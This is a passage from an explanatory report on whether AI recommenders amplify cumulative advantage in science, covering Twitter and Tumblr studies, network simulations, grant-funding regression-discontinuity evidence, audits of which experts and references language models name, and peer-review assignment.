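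The system must also be able to find the specialists. A language model answering from memory may instead name a famous person from a neighbouring field. Even a successful search spreads appointments only if users want different things. If a hundred editors make the same narrow request, the same five people will get all the invitations.

### Twitter's "Who to Follow"

The best observational evidence on a system that recommends people comes from Twitter, which introduced "Who to Follow" in the summer of 2010. The feature showed each user three accounts at a time, usually ones followed by people the user already followed. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) treated the launch as a natural experiment and compared the four weeks before it with the four weeks after.

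The number of new follows rose by 22 percent, from 7.7 to 9.5 million a day. Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, but the largest accounts saw the biggest increase. The rate rose by about 50 percent for accounts with at least 100,000 followers and by about 15 percent for those with fewer than 10,000.

Su and colleagues proved that, in a random network, the kind of algorithm Twitter used recommends accounts roughly in proportion to their number of followers. In data from 2015, the most popular accounts received somewhat fewer recommendations per follower, probably because Twitter had adjusted the algorithm to increase variety. Famous accounts' advantage therefore did not come from being recommended disproportionately often.

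The large accounts' growth rate rose by a larger percentage partly because it started lower. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1 percent a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3 percent. If the recommender added 0.05 percentage points a day to both, the large accounts would grow 50 percent faster than before, and the smaller ones only 17 percent faster. In the 2015 data, users also accepted recommendations of very popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

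This was amplification, yet the largest accounts still had the lowest percentage growth after the launch. In the earlier model's terms, growth on Twitter had a γ below 1, and the recommender seems to have raised γ, but not above 1. A recommender that suggests people in proportion to their record could instead weaken cumulative advantage where people's own choices are more lopsided than that. If an editor always invites the same two reviewers from memory, even a list that favours well-known reviewers might spread the work.

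The study could not measure effects over years. Su and colleagues also noted that, without the feature, users might have turned to general lists of suggested accounts, which could have favoured famous people even more.

In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, an observational study of the blogging site Tumblr, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) found that recommendations favoured popular blogs. Even so, users who received recommendations ended up following sets of blogs that differed more from one another than those of similar users who received none. Greater variety between users is therefore poor evidence that a recommender helps the less popular.

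### Ranking people in simulated networks

Researchers can simulate a network for any length of time, with and without a recommender, but the results depend on their assumptions. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) generated networks of 2,000 people divided into a majority and a minority. Links formed by preferential attachment, though people could also prefer one group to the other. The researchers then ranked everyone once, using PageRank and a version of Who to Follow, so the rankings did not affect later links.

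Minority members were usually under-represented at the top when the majority mostly linked to its own members, but were over-represented when it mostly linked to the minority. Making the list longer did little to help. In some networks, a minority under-represented in the top 5 percent was still under-represented in the top 80 percent.

With preferential attachment alone, the groups were fairly represented, but a few individuals had much higher scores than everyone else. The researchers examined four real networks for comparison, and preferential attachment alone best explained the rankings in the network of citations between physics papers.

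In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated repeated recommendations in a network of 1,000 people. In each of 30 rounds, everyone followed the top person recommended to them and dropped an existing contact at random. Four of the five algorithms made follower counts more unequal. The fifth, Node2Vec, reduced inequality. It places people on a kind of map based on their connections and recommends those nearby. The simulation left out links people might form on their own, and the researchers had not checked it against real data.

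*Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) simulated recommendations of posts among 1,000 users over 10,000 steps. When users mostly connected within their own group, minority scholars' professional posts were less visible under every recommender. The gap grew over time only when the recommender used the strength of existing ties, because each recommendation strengthened the ties used to make the next one. It did not grow when the recommender matched posts by topic or chose them at random. That result favours matching reviewers to manuscripts by subject, provided the match doesn't depend heavily on how much the reviewers have published.

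A recommender's effect can also reverse over time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, simulated networks in which new people kept arriving and making contacts on their own, partly through friends of friends. Recommending friends of friends could reduce inequality at first but increase it in the long run. Some of the effect remained after the researchers switched the recommender off, because the links it had created still influenced whom newcomers met.

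A recommender's effects are hard to test in real systems. In an ordinary experiment, half the users get recommendations and the other half serve as a comparison, but links formed by the first half also change the network around the second. The same could happen if half the editors at a publisher used a tool for finding reviewers. The reviewers it favoured would gain experience, and the other editors might then choose them because of that experience.

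## How can amplified advantage be told from merit?

Editors and funders may choose established people because those people are better, in which case a good recommender should rank them near the top. A researcher who has written forty careful reviews has given evidence of skill that a beginner has not. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that feedback can exaggerate real differences between researchers, but accepts that past winners should win somewhat more often if they are better. The dispute is over how much of established people's lead comes from ability, and whether a recommender increases the part that does not.

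### Compared with what?

Concentration alone can't distinguish amplified advantage from merit, partly because chance also produces it. Even if citations were assigned at random, the most-cited tenth of papers would get more than a tenth of them, because some papers would be picked more often by luck. On the tasks that human experts completed in the citation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, chance alone would have given the top tenth 18.7 percent of citations, nearly twice an even share. The experts gave it 18.9 percent. Similarly, in a small field with few appointments, some people will be well ahead of others by chance.

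The models showed measurable favouritism only when they were limited to citing ten of the 30 papers. With no limit, they cited between 22 and 27 and showed none. An audit that asks a recommender for a long list could therefore miss a preference that matters when an editor wants two names.

The choice of baseline can change the result even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that elite researchers make up 5 percent of a field but get 40 percent of human editors' invitations and 55 percent of an AI tool's recommendations. The AI figure is 11 times their share of the field, but the editors' figure was already 8 times that share. Only the comparison between the AI tool and the editors bears on amplification, and the AI figure is less than 1.4 times the editors' figure. Everyone else's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, a loss of a quarter of their places.

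Even 1.4 may overstate the change in invitations, because editors may not take all their names from the tool. If they took half from it and chose the rest as before, the elite would receive 47.5 percent of invitations, about 1.2 times their previous share.

Neither comparison shows what the elite deserve. The editors' 40 percent may already include some favouritism, so a tool that matched it would be unfair without amplifying anything. Or the editors may have overlooked good people whom the tool found. Published measures often don't make such distinctions clear. According to *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), researchers use "popularity bias" for several distinct ideas and often compare measures without saying which idea they mean.

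When Twitter introduced a personalised home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this group as a baseline to measure how much further politicians' posts reached among users with the personalised timeline. In Canada, the extra reach was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives. These figures probably understate the effect, because people on the old timeline also saw posts that other users had found through the new one and shared.

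An auditor has to adapt that measure before applying it to appointments. In the study, personalisation increased the reach of all the major parties, which was possible because people can see more posts. The number of appointments is limited, so the auditor has to look at shares of appointments.

### Bias in one round

A recommender can be biased without amplifying advantage. If it gives famous names a small unearned bonus but replaces editors who gave them a larger one, the advantage of being famous shrinks.

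Conversely, even an unbiased ranking can turn a tiny lead into a much larger share of appointments, as with Anna and Ben, if editors who used to spread their invitations now always invite the top-ranked person.

Whether either lead then grows depends on how one appointment affects the chance of getting another. A single round of recommendations can't show this. The best evidence comes from grants, where funders have kept records of the people they turned down.

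### Just above and just below the line

Researchers estimate how much a success helps someone's later career by comparing people who barely got it with people who barely missed it. Suppose a panel scores and ranks grant proposals and has enough money to fund the top twenty. The twentieth and twenty-first proposals are probably about equally good, since different reviewers could easily have reversed them, but only one applicant gets a grant. If the careers of people in these two positions later diverge, ability is an unlikely explanation. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. As a check, they also compare neighbours elsewhere in the ranking, such as the eighteenth and nineteenth, who are both funded and whose careers should not diverge.

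In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied this method to the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. They followed recent PhDs who had applied for an early-career grant of €250,000. Over the next eight years, the lowest-ranked winners collected more than twice as much research money as the highest-ranked losers, excluding the first grant. The difference was about €40,000 after four years and €180,000 after eight. Neighbouring applicants elsewhere in the ranking did not differ significantly. By 2018, 28 percent of the narrow winners had become full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

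The first grant does not seem to have made the winners' work measurably better. Applicants just above and just below the funding line did not differ noticeably in publications, citations or h-index, either before or after the competition.

Narrow losers won the next grant up less often than narrow winners partly because fewer of them applied. Of the narrow winners, 59 percent applied and 26 percent won, compared with 40 percent and 10 percent of the narrow losers. So 44 percent of the winners who applied were successful, compared with 25 percent of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won, which would close about a third of the gap. If the calculation uses the winners' success rate instead, the difference in applying explains about half of the gap. These estimates are rough, because the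 losers who tried again may not have been typical. The rest of the gap could come from reviewers who were impressed by the earlier grant, or from the time it gave winners to write a better proposal.

### The replication

A much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025), has since found a smaller effect. Vincent Traag and colleagues analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. An earlier conference abstract by Traag, Brady and colleagues mentioned seven funders and over 80,000 applications, and reported mixed early results.

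Among all early-career applicants, 26 percent of those who won a grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the 11-point gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the applicants, and only two or three points seem to come from the grant itself. Even that effect is uncertain, because the analysis gives about a 9 percent chance that winning brought no advantage. The corresponding Dutch gap was 16 points.

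Few of these programmes had a strict cut-off, so the team estimated where it lay. To include applicants far from the cut-off, they also built a statistical model that inferred each applicant's quality from review scores and citations. An applicant of average quality had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years after a success, and a 29 percent chance after a rejection. Reviewers did not give earlier winners higher scores, and may have given them slightly lower ones. On this evidence, earlier winners have an advantage mainly because they apply again more often. An AI tool that only scores proposals might not affect who applies again, but one that invites people to apply could shrink or widen the gap, depending on whom it invites.

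The Research on Research Institute, which ran the study, announced in *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* that the effect appeared at all the funders, but the detailed results are less uniform. Among applicants near the funding cutoff at Luxembourg's research fund, 46 percent of earlier winners and 14 percent of earlier losers won later grants. At Canada's health research agency, earlier losers did better, with 50 percent winning later grants compared with 38 percent of earlier winners. Most of the differences at individual funders could be due to chance.

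The journal eLife published three reviews alongside the paper. One reviewer said the evidence that the Matthew effect generalises was very strong. Another noted, as the team had acknowledged, that the study counts only later applications to the same funder. It therefore cannot distinguish rejected scientists who won money elsewhere from those who gave up, which could exaggerate the effect. Bol and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting both Dutch and European grants. Reviewers also noted that the model omits influences such as funders' shifts towards new fields, and that the paper does not explain the contrary result at the Austrian Science Fund. There, 23 percent of all early losers later won a grant, compared with 16 percent of early winners.

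### Does early failure make people better?

If rejection improved people's work, it would offset some of the winners' advantage. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed an R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. A near miss predicted more than a 10 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's records. Yet the near-miss scientists who stayed later produced work with more impact than the narrow winners did.

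Scientists who keep applying after a rejection may have been stronger all along. For example, there might be 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, with 50 strong scientists in each group. Rejection discourages all but 40 of the losers, and those 40 are all strong. Sixty winners apply again regardless of how their work is going, and only 30 of them are strong. The returning losers now look better than the returning winners, even though rejection made no one stronger.

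Wang and colleagues knew of this risk and tried removing the least-cited winners until both groups were equally likely to have returned. In the example, removing 20 ordinary winners leaves 30 strong scientists and 10 ordinary ones. As a group, these winners still look worse than the 40 strong losers.

The replication found the same pattern as the American study, but also signs that selection had produced it. Between their two applications, near-miss scientists who later applied again had papers cited at 6.35 times the average for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for narrow winners who applied again. The difference disappeared when the team included people who never reapplied, and also when it looked at a gap of ten years between applications instead of five. One reviewer noted that the effect seemed to come from the Austrian funder alone. These findings give little reason to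 think that early failure compensates people for what they lose.

The same selection problem affects *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of three research worlds, each with 500 AI agents competing for funding over six years. Narrow winners received no detectable extra funding in the following three years. But the comparison included only agents that kept competing throughout, so it could not detect any advantage that arose because losers dropped out, which was the main source of advantage in the replication.

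### Recognition without the money

A grant brings money as well as recognition, so these studies can't show what recognition does by itself. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) came closer by studying scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, had appointed as investigators. The appointment brings a major honour and a generous budget, but neither can improve a paper already in print. If such a paper starts to attract more citations than a similar one, readers are probably responding to its author's new standing.

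The researchers matched 3,636 of the investigators' earlier papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had been cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment.

After the appointment, the investigators' papers gained only a small, brief citation lead over matched papers. The gain was concentrated in papers published in the year before the appointment, which received about 24 extra citations over ten years, while the average matched paper received 68 in total. Papers published two years before the appointment showed no gain on average.

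When the researchers compared papers written after the appointment and matched the scientists only by their past success, the investigators received about 10 more citations per paper. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal reduced this difference by more than a third. Two people with equally good records can produce work of different quality, so an auditor who matches only their CVs may mistake merit for status.

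The appointment mattered most where readers had the least information for judging the work. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for papers on newer topics and for scientists who were less eminent to begin with. However, the control group was made up entirely of prizewinners, so the study compares scientists of high standing with those of even higher standing. The difference between a famous scientist and an unknown one could be much larger.

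### Testing an AI recommender

The simplest test is to swap prestige cues, as Jinadu and colleagues did with papers and others have done with AI judges of manuscripts. If replacing a famous university with an obscure one consistently changes a candidate's rank, the cue must be responsible.

A swap test measures bias in one round. Editors should see the same altered profiles for comparison, since a famous university may sway them more than it sways the tool. The test can show that a cue such as the university affects recommendations, but not how much weight it should get, because the university that hired a candidate may be real evidence of ability when nobody can judge her work directly.

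To test whether a recommendation helps someone's career, an auditor could match candidates as Azoulay and colleagues matched papers. Each pair would have similar work, experience and past appointments until the tool shortlisted one of them, and the auditor would then count both candidates' later appointments. The auditor could also compare candidates just above and below the shortlist's cutoff, which works somewhat like a funding line. If a tool displays ten names, the tenth and eleventh candidates have nearly the same score, but the editor sees only the tenth. Few editors choose the tenth name, though, so this comparison would probably understate the benefit of being listed first.

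Both methods require the developer to keep records of people who did not make the list. They would show only that a place on the list leads to later appointments, which was presumably also true of lists people drew up by hand. Showing that AI amplifies this advantage requires comparing its lists with those drawn up by hand.

Introducing the tool in stages would allow that comparison. A publisher could switch it on for a few journals at a time, in random order, and compare the change at those journals with the change at journals still waiting. Anything that affects all of them, such as a rise in submissions, would cancel out. Grouping the journals by field would help keep reviewers favoured by the tool from turning up at journals that don't yet use it.

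*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which a platform for short-term work introduced a new recommender in randomly chosen regions. The recommender soon changed what the platform showed to users, but the number of items they saved as favourites did not detectably change. A simulation suggested that the cumulative effects would appear only in a longer trial. A publisher that ended its trial after a few months could likewise find that the tool had changed the shortlists and wrongly conclude that it had not affected careers.

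The most direct measure to track over such a trial is the share of selections that go to newcomers. If a newcomer is anyone not already recorded in the database, everyone is a newcomer on the first day, and the share falls as names accumulate even if selectors' behavior doesn't change. Defining newcomers as people with no selection in the previous five years avoids this, provided the records go back that far. The newcomer share can also rise while the leaders pull further ahead, if the tool shifts appointments away from people in the middle, so an auditor should also track the share going to the people selected most often.

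Small changes take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the newcomer share is 20 percent without the tool and 17 percent with it. A trial would need about 2,600 selections in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if selections within a journal tend to resemble one another. A large publisher could collect that many in weeks. An arbitration institution that makes a few hundred appointments a year would need more than a decade, and its developer would probably have replaced the tool several times by then.

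## Whom do language models name as experts, and can users widen the list?

When asked to recommend experts, language models mostly name scientists who are already well known, and the controls available to users have done little to change that. The evidence comes mainly from audits in which researchers give a model the same request many times and check the names against a database of publications. These audits cover a single round of recommendations, so they can't show whether the advantage of well-known scientists grows over time.

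### Why models recall famous people more reliably

A language model usually reproduces an association more reliably if the association appears often in its training text. Scientific writing repeats some names far more than others, because a paper's authors are named again in the reference list of every later paper that cites it.

In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to list, without searching the web, the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions. Half the researchers were among the most-cited quarter of their group and half among the least-cited quarter, though all had more than 100 citations. The score was roughly the share of a person's coauthors that the model listed. The largest model, DeepSeek R1, scored 0.70 for the highly cited half and 0.35 for the less-cited half. Mixtral scored 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 4 Scout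 scored 0.49 and 0.32.

The scoring was generous because it compared only surnames and accepted loose spelling. Highly cited people also tend to have more coauthors, so a wrong guess is more likely to match one by chance. But chance matches probably don't explain the gap, because when the researchers required nearly exact spelling, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.33 and 0.10, a larger relative difference.

All three models did about equally badly on less-cited researchers and differed mainly on famous ones. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that extra capacity helps a model only with people its training text mentions often enough. Three models are too few to establish this, and the smallest, Mixtral, did better than Llama 4 Scout.

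DeepSeek R1 showed no significant gap between highly and less cited researchers in clinical medicine or in sub-Saharan Africa, and neither did Mixtral in North Africa. These exceptions appeared only when Kalhor and Mashhadi checked the names against Google Scholar profiles, which listed about 15 coauthors per person. When they used OpenAlex, an open database that listed about 172, both models showed the gap in every field and region. They think the training text may be more balanced in the exceptional cases. A gap can also close because a model recalls famous researchers badly, and they suggest this may have happened in clinical medicine because its collaborations are complicated.

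Citations only partly explain which researchers language models know about. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things, giving the name and a short description of each. Each name's score is the share of models that stated a specific, correct fact that the description did not give away. Invented people scored almost zero, ordinary working researchers 0.40, and winners of the Nobel, Turing and Fields prizes above 0.95. Among the ordinary researchers, citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores, and the h-index did no better.

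Having a name attached to a well-known piece of work helped more. People who had originated a named AI method scored 0.65 on average, though the method usually scored higher than its inventor. People listed as authors on the system card for GPT-5, a long document describing that model, scored only 0.09. Computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine, even when Li and Shi compared people with similar citation counts. They attribute this to the larger amount of English text written about people at the best-known institutions. A model that recommended people it recognised would therefore favour researchers at MIT and Berkeley more than their citations justify.

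On this evidence, being chosen probably makes a person easier for a language model to recall mainly when it leads to public text that names them. A grant often leads to such text, but an anonymous review or a confidential arbitration usually doesn't.

A model may correctly describe thousands of physicists when given their names, yet name the same few whenever someone asks for a leading physicist. Researchers therefore have to ask for recommendations to find out which names a model gives on its own.

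### The first audit in physics

Three audits of scholar recommendations share the title *Whose Name Comes Up?* In the earliest, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six openly downloadable models on five tasks, three times a day for a month. They asked for the 5 or 100 most influential physicists, for experts in a large and a small subfield, for people active in the 1950s or the 2000s, and for early-career or senior scientists. Finally, they asked for a "statistical twin", someone whose career resembled that of a given person. They then checked the names against American Physical Society records, which go back to 1893.

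Generally, more than 80 percent of the names in the first three tasks belonged to real physicists in the records. The models were less reliable about details, and fewer than three-quarters of the people they named for a particular decade had been active in it.

Scientists based in the United States made up 30 percent of the society's authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models also favoured people with long careers and many publications. About half of Gemma 2 9B's recommendations were Nobel laureates. When the researchers asked for the top five physicists, four of the six models named only men.

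Some of this skew comes from the question the researchers asked, since a list of the five most influential physicists should not resemble a random sample of everyone who has published a physics paper. Americans may also make up more than 30 percent of the most influential scientists, in which case comparing the lists with all authors overstates the bias. With a different baseline, the measured bias can even disappear. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, compared models' lists of AI researchers with a list of scholars who were already prominent, and found no evidence that the models favoured men, white scholars or people from developed countries.

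The requests for early-career scientists are better evidence because fame was not a criterion. Even the model that best matched the requested career stage did so in only slightly more than half of its recommendations, and most models did worse on early-career requests than on senior ones. A user who asks for an early-career scientist may therefore get an established one.

Users may get a wider list by asking for counterparts of a little-known person. In the twin task, Barolo and colleagues asked models for counterparts of a randomly chosen woman in physics, and the people named ranked around the middle of the field, with careers averaging about ten years. When asked for counterparts of famous scientists, the models named other famous scientists. However, the models invented more names in the twin task.

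### How LLMScholarBench scores a list

Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned this approach into a benchmark, LLMScholarBench, which they released in February 2026. They tested 22 models twice a day for a month, again in physics, and calculated nine measures. Three of them matter most here. Factual accuracy is the simplest:

factual accuracy = people on the list found in the database / different people on the list

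It shows whether the people exist, but not whether they are good choices. Separate checks cover whether they are from the right field, decade or career stage.

Diversity measures how evenly the real people on the list are spread across groups. If p_f is the share of them in group f, and there are F groups, then

diversity = −Σ p_f ln(p_f) / ln(F)

The score is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all the groups are equally large. Parity instead compares the list with a reference population, in which group f has a share of q_f:

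parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p_f − q_f|

A parity of 1 means that the list has the same make-up as the population. The two measures can disagree, for example in a field where 80 percent of scientists are men.

| Make-up of the list | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 0 | 0.80 |
| 80% men, 20% women | 0.72 | 1 |
| 50% men, 50% women | 1 | 0.70 |

An all-male list has a higher parity score than one split equally between men and women, because it is closer to the field's actual make-up. A high parity score is therefore weak evidence that a recommender gives a minority a chance.

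Levels of prominence are the groups that matter most for cumulative advantage. The benchmark divides physicists by publications and citations into the bottom 50 percent, the next 30, the next 15 and the top 5. A list drawn entirely from the top 5 percent would score 0 on diversity of prominence and only 0.05 on parity, but it could still score perfectly on gender. The study's main diversity and parity results use gender inferred from names, so an improvement in them does not show that less famous people made the list.

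Switching models had mixed results. Proprietary models named real people more often than openly available models did, and their lists were more balanced by gender. But the people they named were more closely linked by coauthorship, which suggests a narrower group. Larger models were not consistently more accurate than smaller ones, and their lists had lower parity.

### Temperature, instructions and web search

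Espín-Noboa and Méndez then tested three things a user can change. The first was temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T before choosing, so 1/T has the same effect as γ in the model of Anna and Ben. If one of two names starts with an 80 percent chance and the other with 20 percent, the first has a 94 percent chance at a temperature of 0.5 and a 67 percent chance at 2.

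In the audit, raising the temperature changed the names from one request to the next but made the lists hardly more diverse or more representative of physicists. The lists also contained more errors and were more often unusable, mainly in the openly available models. Perhaps the next most likely names are about as famous as the first, and the models can produce few real names beyond them. Random choices within a name can also combine one person's first name with another's surname.

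As on Tumblr, more varied lists may not help lesser-known experts. If a hundred editors each got a slightly different list of eminent physicists, the work would spread among those physicists without reaching anyone less famous.

Explicit instructions had more effect. The researchers asked for lists of 100 experts that were diverse in general, balanced by gender or ethnicity, or limited to people with more or fewer than 1,000 citations. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity but reduced the share of names that belonged to real scientists. Asking for only women reduced accuracy the most, while asking for only men had little effect. Most instructions also made the models refuse more often.

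The diversity measure counts only people found in the database, so invented women did not produce the gain. The loss of accuracy fits what Kalhor and Mashhadi found about recall. An instruction can direct a model towards people its training text rarely mentions, but it can't supply the information about them that the text lacks.

Asking for gender balance barely changed parity, which can stay the same even when the share of women rises. In the example above, lists with 10 percent and 30 percent women both have a parity of 0.90, since each is ten points away from the share of women in the population. The diversity score, however, is 0.47 for the first list and 0.88 for the second. A user therefore has to decide whether the list should reflect the field as it is or give more room to people the field has overlooked.

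The third control was web search, which the researchers tested only on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Search slightly improved factual accuracy in some tasks and did not reduce it in the others. It also made the lists less diverse by gender and ethnicity, and the people on them slightly more alike. According to the study's summary, search reduced parity too, but the detailed results show parity mostly stable, with small declines in one task. Search also favours people who are easy to find online.

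None of the three controls improved both accuracy and parity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend having one part of the system propose candidates, another match them to a database and a third supply the evidence. A user could then see whether a newcomer was missing from the database or had never been proposed. To learn how good the newcomer was, the system would still need exploration that learns from outcomes.

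### Who asks, and for how many names

The third audit, by Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), extended the tests to 43 models and six disciplines, from biology to sociology. The prompts, written in English, Spanish or German, presented the user as either a PhD student looking for an adviser or a recruiter looking for staff, in one of five countries. They asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors. The team sent 928,800 requests and checked the answers against records of 6.7 million scholars.

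The choice of model accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of the explained variation in the four main measures of representation. The prompt's language and the user's role also had almost no effect, but the user's country mattered. Prompts that placed the user in Japan produced the most heavily cited scholars and the least varied lists. The researchers suspect that databases sometimes merge people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet, which would make one person's record look unusually impressive.

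The parity score for publication counts was about 0.35 higher for lists of ten than for single names, but largely because of how the score is constructed, as the researchers point out. They divided scholars into three equal groups by number of publications. Under the parity formula above, a list of one name would always score 1/3, whether the person was a star or a beginner. Ten scholars chosen at random would score about 0.82 on average, a gain of 0.49. The observed gain is therefore not evidence that longer lists are fairer, although the comparison is rough because the researchers could score only people they found in the audit's database.

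Longer lists also contained more mistakes. The share of recommended people who worked mainly in the requested field was about 42 percentage points lower for ten names than for one. An editor who asks for extra names to find someone less obvious may therefore get people from the wrong field.

The models again did better with senior people. Recommendations matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points more often for senior professors than for junior ones. Part of this gap may come from defining "junior" as no more than ten years since a first publication, which excludes many junior professors who first published as students. Still, the result agrees with the physics audit, and here too fame was not one of the requested criteria.

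### Newer models

These audits used models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, which their developers have since replaced. Newer models may recall more people. Li and Shi found that recognition rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 a year across successive models, but this does not show that less famous people caught up with more famous ones.

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked newer models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European countries. The July 2026 test covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all with web search switched on. The models named a person in about 26 percent of 2,400 answers, ranging from 9 percent for Gemini to 38 percent for Grok. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a company that studies how visible businesses are in AI answers.

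Even with search switched on, models did not always use it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sources in 23 percent of its answers. Answers that named someone were slightly more likely to cite that person's own website. A newcomer might therefore become easier to recommend by publishing a website, but the study did not test whether this helps.

Żatuchin also compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn, and the models named only 26 of them. This does not by itself show extreme concentration, because most of the people the models named were not on the list. An auditor who tracked only a fixed list of candidates could therefore miss most of the people who benefited. The study did not compare the named professionals' standing with that of their competitors, so it can't show whether the newer models favour established people.

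### When models suggest references

Language models also help researchers choose what to cite, which could affect later rankings of experts.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), researchers removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements from memory. About 64 percent of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, number of authors and title length.

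Deleting references that GPT-4 invented may make the imbalance worse. When GPT-4 suggested a paper that did not exist, the reference the human authors had used tended to have few citations. Deleting the invented references would therefore mostly leave gaps where less famous work belonged. Searching for real replacements would avoid this, provided the search did not also favour well-known papers.

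A larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers from many disciplines. Only about 43 percent of the suggestions matched a real paper, although strict matching probably missed some. Of the matches, around 90 percent were among the top tenth most cited in their field and year, and more than 60 percent were in the top hundredth, over twice the rate among the papers' own references. The suggestions still had more citations when the researchers compared them with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references.

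The model suggested fewer of the authors' own earlier papers than people do. Self-citation can favour established researchers because they have more of their own work to cite. However, references to other people's work can still go to papers that already have many citations. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) also found a bias towards popular papers when models supplied citations in computational linguistics, but the researchers warn that it may be specific to the conferences they studied.

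Tools that search real databases avoid most invented references, but they still have to choose among the papers they find. Alemohammad and colleagues studied this choice with citation counts hidden and found that eleven models favoured the same papers. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared in about 30 requests. Even the best mixture of models left 55 percent of the excess concentration. The experts had only selected papers, while the models had also written reviews, but the concentration remained when the models only selected papers.

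Rewording the papers' titles and abstracts showed that their content accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. The models weren't shown citation counts, so they may have favored certain topics or kinds of result. They may also have learned from their training text which kinds of paper researchers cite, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Every paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so the experiment also excluded obscure papers and classics.

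A shared taste could create new winners, because it does not depend directly on a paper's record. But like the constant prejudice in the model of Anna and Ben, it would raise the same papers' odds at every choice. If human readers then cited papers in proportion to their existing citations, the favoured papers' lead would keep growing.

### What users do with the names

None of these audits measured what people did with the lists or references. Espín-Noboa and Méndez leave to future work whether users accept the recommendations. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point to a hiring experiment in which people followed biased AI recommendations up to 90 percent of the time, but choosing a reviewer or a paper to cite may be different. An editor who knows the field would already have thought of most of the famous names, so a list of them may change little. A student or journalist new to the field is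 more likely to rely on the list and less likely to notice who is missing.

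## What does AI do to advantage in peer review and grants?

AI can affect advantage in peer review by helping to choose reviewers and by scoring the work. The evidence on scoring is much better. Many language models rate the same text higher when it is attributed to a famous author or a leading university, though the effect is often small and some models show none. The main experiments did not give the same altered texts to human reviewers, so they can show that models are biased but not whether they are more biased than people.

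### How tools match reviewers to papers

A tool like Reviewer Finder gives an editor a ranked list of possible reviewers for one manuscript, but a large conference has to find reviewers for thousands of papers at once. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,814 submissions for 2026 and needed about 80,000 reviews (Alharbi, 2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*). At four papers per reviewer, ICLR would need about 20,000 people, so it could not rely on a small circle of well-known researchers.

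Conference software usually gives each pairing of a reviewer and a paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's own publications and sometimes on which papers the reviewer has asked for. It then searches for the best overall assignment. If s_ij is the score of reviewer i for paper j, and x_ij is 1 when that reviewer gets that paper and 0 otherwise, the software maximises

total score = Σ s_ij x_ij

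while giving every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

The limit on workload can change who gets chosen. Suppose Anna scores 0.9 for one paper and 0.7 for another, while Ben scores 0.8 and 0.3. Two editors searching separately would both see Anna at the top of their lists. But if each person can review only one paper, the software gives the first paper to Ben and the second to Anna, because their scores then total 1.5 rather than 1.2. Ben is chosen because Anna can't review both papers, though he still needs enough publications for the software to score him.

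In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) cite a 1994 finding from economics that about 17 percent of invited referees declined, and 5 percent of those who accepted took more than six months or never sent a report. Editors therefore have good reason to return to referees who delivered last time, and a tool trained on delivery records would learn to do the same. Someone who has never reviewed has no such record. This may partly explain why a minority of researchers do most of the reviewing.

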